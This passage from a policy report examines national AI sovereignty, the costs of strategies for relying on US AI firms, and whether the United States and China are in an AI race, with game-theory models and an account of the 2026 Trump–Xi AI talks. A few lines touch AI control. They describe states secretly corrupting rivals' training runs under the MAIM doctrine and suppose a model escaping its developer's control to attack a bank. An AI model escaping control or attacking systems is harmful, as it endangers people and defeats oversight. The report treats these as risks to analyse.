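| Stargate UAE | UAE | United States | United States |
| Huawei's in China | China | China | China |

Even OVHcloud, which does well on the first two questions, would need an American license to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced chips it already owns. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* concludes that national data centers only move a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another.

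### What each strategy costs

Governments can respond in several ways, and most combine more than one. The cost estimates in the table come from Woodward and Rogoyski for domestic servers and open-weight models, and from Abecassis and colleagues for the pooled project.

| Strategy | Cost | Protects against | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate guaranteed access | Little money, but often political concessions | Sudden or selective cutoffs | The supplying state breaks its promise |
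| Run models on domestic servers | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a foreign online service | Chips for expansion are still imported |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Less than $10 million per model | Withdrawal of the model, and neglect of local languages | The next version may be closed |
| Join a pooled frontier project | Billions of dollars per model by 2028, and tens of billions for infrastructure | Exclusion from the frontier | Imported chips and disputes among members |
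| Host an American-run campus | $30 billion for Stargate UAE's first gigawatt | Shortage of local compute | American licenses, and attack in wartime |

### Promises of access

A contract with a developer is the cheapest protection, but the developer cannot honor the contract if its government forbids it to. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access to the models in June.

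A treaty would be stronger because it would bind the government that gives the order. It could require advance notice, published criteria and continued access for organizations that defend hospitals or power grids. But trade agreements usually let a state break its commitments for national security reasons, and the US government would probably insist on the same exception. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and India belong to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for chip supply chains, but the June order made no exception for their citizens.

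Guarantees can also require political concessions. The UAE had to limit its cooperation with China to get American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski expect Washington to ask other countries for similar concessions, such as security commitments or purchases from approved suppliers, in return for continued access to models.

The United States is trying to make its technology more attractive through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025 and the Commerce Department launched that October. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for particular countries, and the government can support the packages it selects with loans and guarantees. A buyer could get a working system sooner and more cheaply than by assembling one itself. But the order requires every package to comply with US export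 controls, so buying one gives no protection against a new restriction. A country that gets every layer from American companies would also have more to replace if Washington cut it off.

### Running models at home

A government that runs a downloaded model on its own servers is safe from a shutdown but gives up some quality. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones.

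For many purposes that is good enough. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that people who defend computer networks spend much of their time sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first, and don't need the best model for this. Reaching a given level of performance also gets cheaper. According to a 2024 estimate they cite, better algorithms halve the compute needed about every eight months, which is a reduction by a factor of about 23 over three years. Matching a model that cost $50 million to train in 2023 would therefore cost about $2 million in 2026, even without cheaper chips.

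The lag matters more when attackers have better models. A hostile intelligence service can use the newest models through ordinary accounts under false names, or develop its own, while the hospital it attacks relies on last year's. Older models give a country a working fallback, but it would still be better off with access to frontier models.

Future open models may also be harder to get. China's draft export controls of October 2026 would give officials advance notice of new releases. Reports in July that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models led 179 founders and companies to write to the administration in protest. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a separate statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite to policymakers that week. If the US government restricted these models, it could cut off both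 the American models and the fallback of a country that relied on an American website for downloads. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough servers to run them.

Abecassis and colleagues object that even open models come with legal conditions. Meta's license for Llama, for example, prohibits most military uses. This is a real obstacle for a defense ministry in peacetime, but a license is a much weaker control than the ability to cut off access. Meta could sue a ministry that broke the terms, but it could not disable the ministry's copy of the model.

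### European and multinational projects

Nine days before the June order, the European Commission published a technological sovereignty package with two main proposals, Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act. The second is meant to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years. The Commission estimated that the whole package would take €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over a decade, but had not settled who would pay. Both proposals need approval from the European Parliament and member governments.

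The package would do less to favor European suppliers than its name suggests. Nolan reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, leaving the rest open to suppliers from anywhere. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called it "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure. The funding is also modest by the industry's standards. Spread evenly over ten years, $490 billion is $49 billion a year for chips, data centers, cloud services, AI and software across 27 countries. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, and according to AI Frontiers its models still lagged behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

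The EU also wants to build four or five "gigafactories," each with about 100,000 AI chips. Five of them together would have fewer chips than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has, and European companies would pay roughly twice as much as American ones for industrial electricity.

Abecassis and colleagues think that middle-sized countries could reach the frontier if they worked together. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so countries save little by sharing it. But training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries that train one together can each pay a tenth. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, or about $2 billion for each of ten partners, which a rich country can afford. However, the projected cost nearly doubles every year, so the partners would have to keep raising their contributions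 to stay at the frontier.

They would also need skilled AI researchers. The group notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure makes recruitment look easier than it would be, because it would count a French researcher who has worked in California for 20 years and has no plans to leave. A joint project might attract some of these people with good salaries and a public purpose, but its members would have to agree on where to put the cluster, who could use it first and what the model should refuse to do.

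Others propose less ambitious forms of pooling. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* recommends sharing just enough compute to make dependence reversible, without trying to match the United States or China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that allies join a frontier project led by the United States. Joining would bring allies closer to the frontier than a project of their own would, but Washington would still have the most power over the joint project.

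### The Galileo comparison

Supporters of European AI often mention Galileo, the satellite navigation system that the EU built even though its ally, the United States, offered GPS for free. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the signal in a crisis after that. European governments approved Galileo in 2002 over American objections and spent roughly €10 billion on it. It began offering services in 2016.

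Woodward and Rogoyski think the parallel between AI and GPS is close. Europe, Russia and China developed their own navigation systems because they might lose access to GPS, and no American promise could be completely reliable. They argue that promises about AI are even less reliable, since private companies own the models and have obligations to their shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

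Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, is a good argument for having a fallback but a poor one for trying to match the frontier. It took 14 years from approval to first services, and it could still catch up because people wanted much the same thing from satellite navigation in 2016 as in 2002. A European model that took 14 years to match the best models of 2026 would be obsolete by the time it was ready. Navigation satellites also last a decade or more, while AI developers have to replace their chips much sooner.

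People mostly use Galileo alongside GPS. When Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, phones relied on GPS and other systems. A downloaded backup model would work in much the same way. It would cost far less than a European frontier project and would have replaced most of what users lost in June.

Galileo also shows what can go wrong in a joint project. Britain helped build it but lost access to the encrypted signal reserved for government use after leaving the EU. In 2024, Europe launched Galileo satellites on American SpaceX rockets because its own new rocket was late. Europe could accept that dependence because SpaceX could not take the satellites back after launch. Imported AI chips also keep working after delivery, but the United States now claims the right to restrict what their owners do with them.

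### Gulf campuses and the attacks of March 2026

Gulf governments have gone further than most in paying for American technology on their own territory. The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Saudi Arabia's Humain plans to spend more than $100 billion to reach 2,200 megawatts of data center capacity. These countries get compute that others lack, and some bargaining power because American developers are short of compute. They still need American licenses, and the war of 2026 showed that they had also taken on a military risk.

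Amazon said that on March 1, drones directly hit two of its data centers in the UAE and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Iran said it had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

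Cloud companies divide a region into separate zones so that a fire or power failure in one leaves the others running, and customers keep copies of their systems in more than one zone. The drones knocked out two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE on the same day. The usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026). Banking and payments suffered outages (Kahn, 2026), and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

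Civilian ownership gives a data center limited protection in war. Under the laws of war, an attacker may target a civilian building only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. Iran's statement did not prove that the Amazon sites met this test. But a bank that rents cloud servers usually can't tell whether an army is using the same building, and an attacker may not know or care.

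The attacks also suggest that data isn't always safest at home. A government that requires hospitals and banks to keep all their data inside the country protects that data from some foreign orders but makes it easier to destroy by bombing. Ukraine changed its rules days before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 so that it could move government data to servers abroad. Estonia keeps backups in Luxembourg under an agreement that gives them legal protection much like an embassy's. Small countries that fear both a foreign shutdown and a foreign attack could run models at home and keep a second copy with an ally.

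### Can dependence be tolerable?

Most countries import essential goods without trying to make them all at home, and some analysts think they should treat AI the same way. The World Bank points out that computing power is easy to trade across borders, and advises governments to build domestic data centers only where they would be viable and cost-effective. Brookings (2026) finds that almost no country could control every layer of AI, from minerals to applications, and recommends reducing the risks through alliances.

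On this view, suppliers can't afford to abandon their foreign customers. Anthropic needs its foreign sales to help pay for its compute. AI Frontiers adds that Europe could make itself more valuable by hosting data centers, since American developers badly need capacity. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent a competitor's cluster.

The June order exposed the weakness in this argument. Foreign revenue gave Anthropic a reason to keep serving customers abroad, but the company still had to obey the US government. Washington lifted the order after 18 days, but there is little evidence that it did so because of foreign customers' losses.

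AI Frontiers also attributes Washington's July 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell chips to China to the importance of the Chinese market, but China's control over rare earths explains it better. This suggests that allies would get more leverage from supplies American companies can't replace, such as Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory, than from their spending on American models. They would be reluctant to use that leverage, because withholding machines or memory would hurt their own companies and reduce everyone's supply of chips, including their own.

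Dependence on foreign AI firms is therefore tolerable for work that can stop for a few weeks or move to another model, which includes most of what people in these countries now do with AI. It is much harder to justify for a hospital's emergency systems or the defense of a power grid. Even fairly small countries can afford to protect those uses by running a downloaded model on domestic servers, and other users can still buy the best model available.

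## Is there an AI race between the United States and China?

The United States justifies many of the policies that worry other countries by saying that it is in an AI race with China and has to win. In July 2026, President Trump told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" and that he wanted as few guardrails as possible, according to Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026).

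Race framing, the description of AI development as a contest that one side will win, combines three claims: that the United States and China are competing, that whoever crosses a finish line first will gain lasting dominance, and that a country that holds back, for example by making its developers test their models for longer, will lose. Many critics of race framing accept the first claim but reject the other two.

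Whether the United States and China are in an AI race affects how governments treat AI firms. If there is a race that one country can win, a government has strong reasons to treat its leading developers as strategic assets and restrict their foreign sales. Otherwise, foreign sales may be one of the main ways a country benefits from AI.

### What are the two countries competing for?

Both governments openly want to lead. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and the introduction describes a race for "global dominance." In 2017, China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese commentators talk about a race too. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed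 AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026.

Two countries can compete in AI without pursuing the same goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before the United States does. He accepts that China competes hard in AI, but warns that Americans who prepare for a race to superintelligence could provoke one.

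Chinese policy documents mostly support this view. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It covers factories, farms, hospitals and government offices, and sets no date for superintelligence. The national AI fund is worth less than a tenth of what Meta alone planned to invest in 2026.

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's chips is better evidence of its priorities than its documents are, because it shows what officials would give up. A government that expected the first superintelligence to settle the contest within a few years would probably let its developers buy every H200 they could get. Chinese officials instead limited purchases to protect the market for Chinese chips. They seem to care more about long-term self-reliance than a short sprint, or else they think Washington could at any time stop a sprint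 that depends on American chips.

However, Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek aims to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in 2025 of going on to superintelligence. The Chinese government could adopt these goals if it came to believe that they were within reach, and a secret state program would not appear in public plans. The public record therefore supports the view that the two countries are competing for leadership in AI, but it does not show that China's government is racing to reach artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, the goal that many Americans have in mind.

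### The case for a finish line

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a country's small lead in AI would grow into a large one once models can replace human AI researchers. A developer could then run a huge number of copies of such a model, which Aschenbrenner thinks could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. The country that got there first would then improve its systems faster than its rival.

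Aschenbrenner expects the lead in AI to produce a lead in weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition with much newer technology defeated Iraq's large army in weeks and lost few soldiers. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

Dario Amodei has made a more cautious version of the argument. In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, he wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might be alone at the frontier for a time. He was unsure how long this would last, but he thought a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can help build better AI systems.

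The AI Action Plan defines winning differently, by how many people and companies build on American technology. It predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain wide economic and military benefits. But customers can later switch to another country's technology. The plan also compares the contest to the space race, which is an awkward precedent for lasting dominance because the Soviet Union remained a rival superpower for two decades after the United States reached the Moon first in 1969.

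Atomic weapons are a harder test because they were decisive in a way Moon landings were not. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, but its lead did not prevent the Soviet Union from building them. Aschenbrenner could reply that the United States had few bombs in those years, chose not to use them against the Soviet Union, and could not use them to design better ones. His case therefore rests mainly on how quickly AI can improve itself.

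Computing power may limit that speed. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a million extra AI researchers would have to share the same data centers. Such a limit would make a sudden leap less likely, but it would favor the United States, which has far more compute than China.

A rival can also catch up by copying. Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Those percentages are based on which chatbot's answers people prefer, which is a poor guide to military power. In hacking tests that the British and American governments ran in July 2026, the best closed models were still far ahead of the leading Chinese open-weight model. American developers therefore do have leads of several months, which may matter in a crisis, but so far they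 have had to keep improving their models to stay ahead.

### Inventing a technology or spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that looking for a finish line is the wrong way to judge national power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which are useful in many industries. He argues that such a technology changes the balance of economic power when one country spreads it through its whole economy better than others do. The country that invents it, or dominates the industry that makes it, may gain much less.

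Ding tests this against three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time. But the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, and Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardized parts through American manufacturing, helped by wide training in mechanical engineering. A century later, Japan dominated memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding argues that American companies were better at putting computers to use, partly because American universities trained more software engineers.

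This kind of change is slow. The first central power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories saw most of the productivity gains from electric motors in the 1920s, after engineers had redesigned buildings and production lines around them. A hospital that buys access to an excellent model must similarly reorganize its work before its doctors can treat more patients.

If Ding is right, the United States should worry less about whether a Chinese model matches an American one this year and more about how many of its own companies, schools and hospitals can use AI well. Export controls would protect only a small part of its advantage. China's AI Plus plan would also look like a more serious challenge than any single model, although Ding has argued elsewhere that China has been much better at inventing technologies than spreading them.

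Ding's theory explains economic power over decades, whereas Aschenbrenner worries about military power over a few years. A country could use a model to break into an enemy's computer networks without redesigning its factories. AI might also spread faster than electricity did, since a capable model can do some of the work of adapting a business to use it. Ding's theory rests on only three cases, none of which involved a technology that could do research.

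For ordinary economic growth, Ding's evidence is stronger than the case for a finish line, because it explains what happened in several countries, while the finish line is a forecast. The military case is harder to settle. People should expect AI to follow Ding's pattern unless they think it will soon automate most AI research, which would give them a reason to set the historical record aside.

### Does restraint mean defeat?

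Amodei gave the clearest argument against restraint in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). If every company in the democracies slowed down, he wrote, authoritarian countries would continue, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them. He preferred to deny China chips, which would give the democracies a buffer of a few years to build AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner also wanted a large lead, partly so that American developers would have time to stop and fix safety problems.

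By September 2026, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. President Trump responded a day after Amodei spoke, blaming "negative forces" for the warnings and saying that "whoever wins AI wins," according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He also argued that winning would help deal with the technology's risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

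Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice." Its supporters believe that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri argues that this belief requires three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow developers down a great deal, and that moving faster makes a country safer overall.

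Abiri disputes all three. On the cost of rules, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies, and that environmental standards helped create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. Abiri also cites a research review that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. The comparison with environmental rules supports rules that push companies toward better products. It is less useful for a rule that makes a developer wait three months before releasing a model, because that rule is meant to cause delay.

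On safety, Abiri argues that a country without safeguards can hurt itself however far ahead it is. Criminals or terrorists may use its models to help develop biological weapons, and its developers may release systems they cannot control. This is the strongest of the three objections because it holds even if a lead lasts. A government would still have to show that a particular rule reduces one of these dangers enough to justify the delay.

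Both countries already restrain their developers to some extent. China's rules on emotional companions led ByteDance and Alibaba to shut down popular features in July 2026. The US government caused the shutdown of Anthropic's two best models in June, and the United States was still ahead when they came back. Even the AI Action Plan, which criticizes "onerous" regulation, calls for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. These examples show that a country can restrain its developers somewhat without losing the race. They provide little evidence about a pause of a year or more, during which a country could lose its lead if its rival kept going.

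### Two small games

Game theory can show what each side has to believe for racing to make sense. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or restrain themselves, without knowing the other's choice. Each column in the table is a separate game. The numbers are payoffs to one country, with higher being better, and the other country has the same payoffs.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
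|---|---|---|
| Both countries restrain themselves | 3 | 4 |
| This country restrains itself alone | 0 | 0 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other country holds back, racing gives 4 instead of 3. If the other country races, racing gives 1 instead of 0. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have gotten 3 if they had held back. Trust does not help, because a country that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

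The stag hunt takes its name from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Here the best choice depends on what a country expects. If *p* is the probability that the other country will restrain itself, the average payoffs are:

Restrain: 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*

Race: 3 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or when *p* is greater than two-thirds. A country that sees a 50% chance that the other will show restraint should race, because racing gives 2.5 and restraint gives 2. At 80%, it should show restraint, because restraint gives 3.2 and racing gives 2.8. Two countries that both want an agreement can therefore end up racing because neither trusts the other enough.

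The games differ mainly in whether winning alone is better than mutual restraint, so much of the disagreement about restraint is about what winning would bring. People who expect the winner to gain lasting dominance will rank winning alone highest, as in the prisoner's dilemma, while those who think the winner's lead would soon fade, or that the winner might lose control of its own system, will rank mutual restraint highest.

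A safe lead also gives a country more reason to restrain itself. If it is far enough ahead that restraining itself alone gives a payoff of 1 instead of 0, restraint is the better choice in the stag hunt once *p* is above one-half. This supports Amodei's idea of using a lead to build more carefully. But the lead makes restraint less risky only for the country that holds it, and the country behind may feel more pressure to race.

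Real governments also make such choices repeatedly. Suppose two countries play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each holds back until the other races, then races forever. A country that races first gets 4 once and then 1 every year, instead of 3 every year. It does at least as well by holding back if it values each year at least one-third as much as the year before. A finish line would undermine this arrangement, because a country that wins for good does not have to fear what its rival does next year. Secrecy would also undermine it, because a country can't respond to a violation it can't see.

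Better information about rivals can also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, where each team could move faster by cutting safety precautions. They found that the danger could rise as teams learned more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risks. Governments that want an agreement may therefore do better to share information about safety measures and compliance than about their models' exact capabilities.

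All these numbers are invented, and nobody can measure what superintelligence would be worth to a government. Countries can also choose from many degrees of restraint, and their leaders may care more about elections or their own companies than about a national payoff.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could give one country dominance, but think this makes an open race more dangerous. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state that sees its rival approaching dominance will sabotage the rival's project.

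Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, a state could begin by spying on its rival's developers and then secretly corrupt their training runs. If that failed, it could attack power stations or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centers. Since each side knows the other can do this, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

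Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are partly replying to calls for a national crash program. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Such a project would need huge data centers that Chinese satellites could easily see, and the three warn that China might respond with sabotage. They still want the United States to compete by making more of its own chips and using AI in its economy and armed forces. They also want governments to keep dangerous models and chips away from terrorists.

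In the prisoner's dilemma above, the threat of sabotage would reduce the reward for racing alone. If sabotage succeeds half the time, and success leaves both sides with 1, as if both had raced, a country that races alone gets an average of 2.5, less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which restraint is the better choice when the chance that the other side will restrain itself is above 50%. With these payoffs, sabotage has to succeed more than a third of the time to turn the game into a stag hunt.

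This calculation leaves out the proposal's main danger, which is that sabotage could start a war. Bombing a data center in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power. Iran's drone attacks in March 2026 showed that data centers are easy to damage, but those sites were in the Gulf, and a war had already begun.

A government would also have to know when to act. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but a training run that produces a dangerous model looks much like one that produces a better chatbot. The most important advance might be a new algorithm that needs no new data center. If engineers have already copied a model's weights to another site, destroying the data center where they trained it will only slow its use. A state that fears missing the right moment may attack too early, perhaps because of a mistaken intelligence report.

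Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to reduce these risks by having governments agree on which projects would provoke a response, put large data centers far from cities, and let the other side inspect them. These steps are sensible, but they require much of the trust that the threat of sabotage was supposed to replace. The proposal is more convincing as a warning about how China might react to an American crash program than as a way to keep the peace.

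### Who benefits from race language?

Companies have good reasons to tell legislators that the country is in a race. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, on topics from general rules for AI to journalism and election deepfakes. Leach looked for the stories participants used to explain what AI does and how the government should respond. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and some of their stories made other approaches to regulation seem impractical or even anti-American.

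The hearings are a useful sample because their official subject was oversight, so a senator or witness who raised national rivalry chose to do so. But they come from one subcommittee under Democratic control, and one researcher interpreted them from an openly critical position. The method can identify the arguments people used, but it cannot show that those arguments changed any senator's vote.

Abiri gives examples from lobbying. In March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030," and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition." OpenAI also used the race to argue that developers should be free to train on copyrighted works, which has little to do with military security. These are only two of the thousands of submissions the government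 received, so they show that leading companies made the argument, but not how common it was.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in general. Fifteen said that the industry influenced policy by shaping the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews support the idea that companies can spread a convenient story, but they don't show that the AI race is such a story. The experts' impressions are also weaker evidence than records of what officials read and changed.

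An argument can serve a company's interests and still be true, so the company's motives are a reason to check its evidence more carefully. Finding out whether China is close behind, or whether a lead would last, requires looking at chips, models and Chinese policy.

A company's warning about China is more likely to be sincere if the company loses money by acting on it. Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing Chinese-owned customers, so its concern was probably sincere, whether or not it was correct. OpenAI, by contrast, paired its warning with requests that would have saved it money.

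Advocates of opposite policies also use the language of a race. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that the United States would win by selling chips to China, while Amodei argued that it would win by withholding them. Critics are therefore right that the word "race" can make a policy sound urgent, but a government needs other grounds for choosing between policies.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

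The two governments were also negotiating over AI while American officials promised to win the race. They held talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) notes that it would be the first under the Trump administration. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

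At the September summit, the United States and China committed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel through which either government could contact the other about an AI incident. Both governments published these terms, with small differences. The American version comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese version from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

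In November, the leaders met again in Shenzhen. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions.

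| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "Super Intelligence Dialogue," next exchange by November 2026 | "AI Dialogue," next exchange in November 2026 |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" (September) | Agreed | Not among the eight listed outcomes |
| Human control (November) | Humans involved in any military decision, and no autonomous AI in major military actions | Xi said that AI should always remain under human control |

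The disagreement over names is minor. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Chinese officials kept their usual term. However, in Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the Shenzhen meeting, Trump calls for more cooperation on "super intelligence," energy and farm products, a line the English report omits.

The missing military commitment is more important. Bessent's account may be accurate, since governments often leave things out of public summaries and Xi's remark about human control is consistent with it. But until Beijing confirms the commitment, other countries have only an American official's description of what China promised.

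Bessent's own descriptions also differ. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first, broader version could prevent a drone from choosing its own target, while the narrower one would allow a general to order an attack and leave every later decision to machines. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

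The incident channel is also unfinished. Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments had not said which incidents were serious enough to report or what they would tell each other. In mid-November, they still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither of Xinhua's reports on the Shenzhen meeting mentions the channel or the dialogue.

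A working channel would still be useful. If an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked a Chinese bank, officials in Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident before Chinese leaders decided how to respond. The two militaries also agreed in September to complete a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs but that analysts valued working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

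None of these terms slows down AI development. Neither government promised to limit the size of its training runs, delay a model or let the other inspect its data centers. The talks may make each side slightly more confident that the other will show restraint in a crisis, but they give it almost no reason to expect restraint in research. Bessent presented the military understanding as separate from the competition. In the same interview, he said American developers had to stay ahead because that was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

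The two governments also kept restricting each other's technology while they talked. Washington filed its rule on foreign data centers three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China had proposed its own controls on AI exports a month earlier. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen says the two sides may prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, which could build trust. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they could turn Bessent's description into a text that both governments publish.
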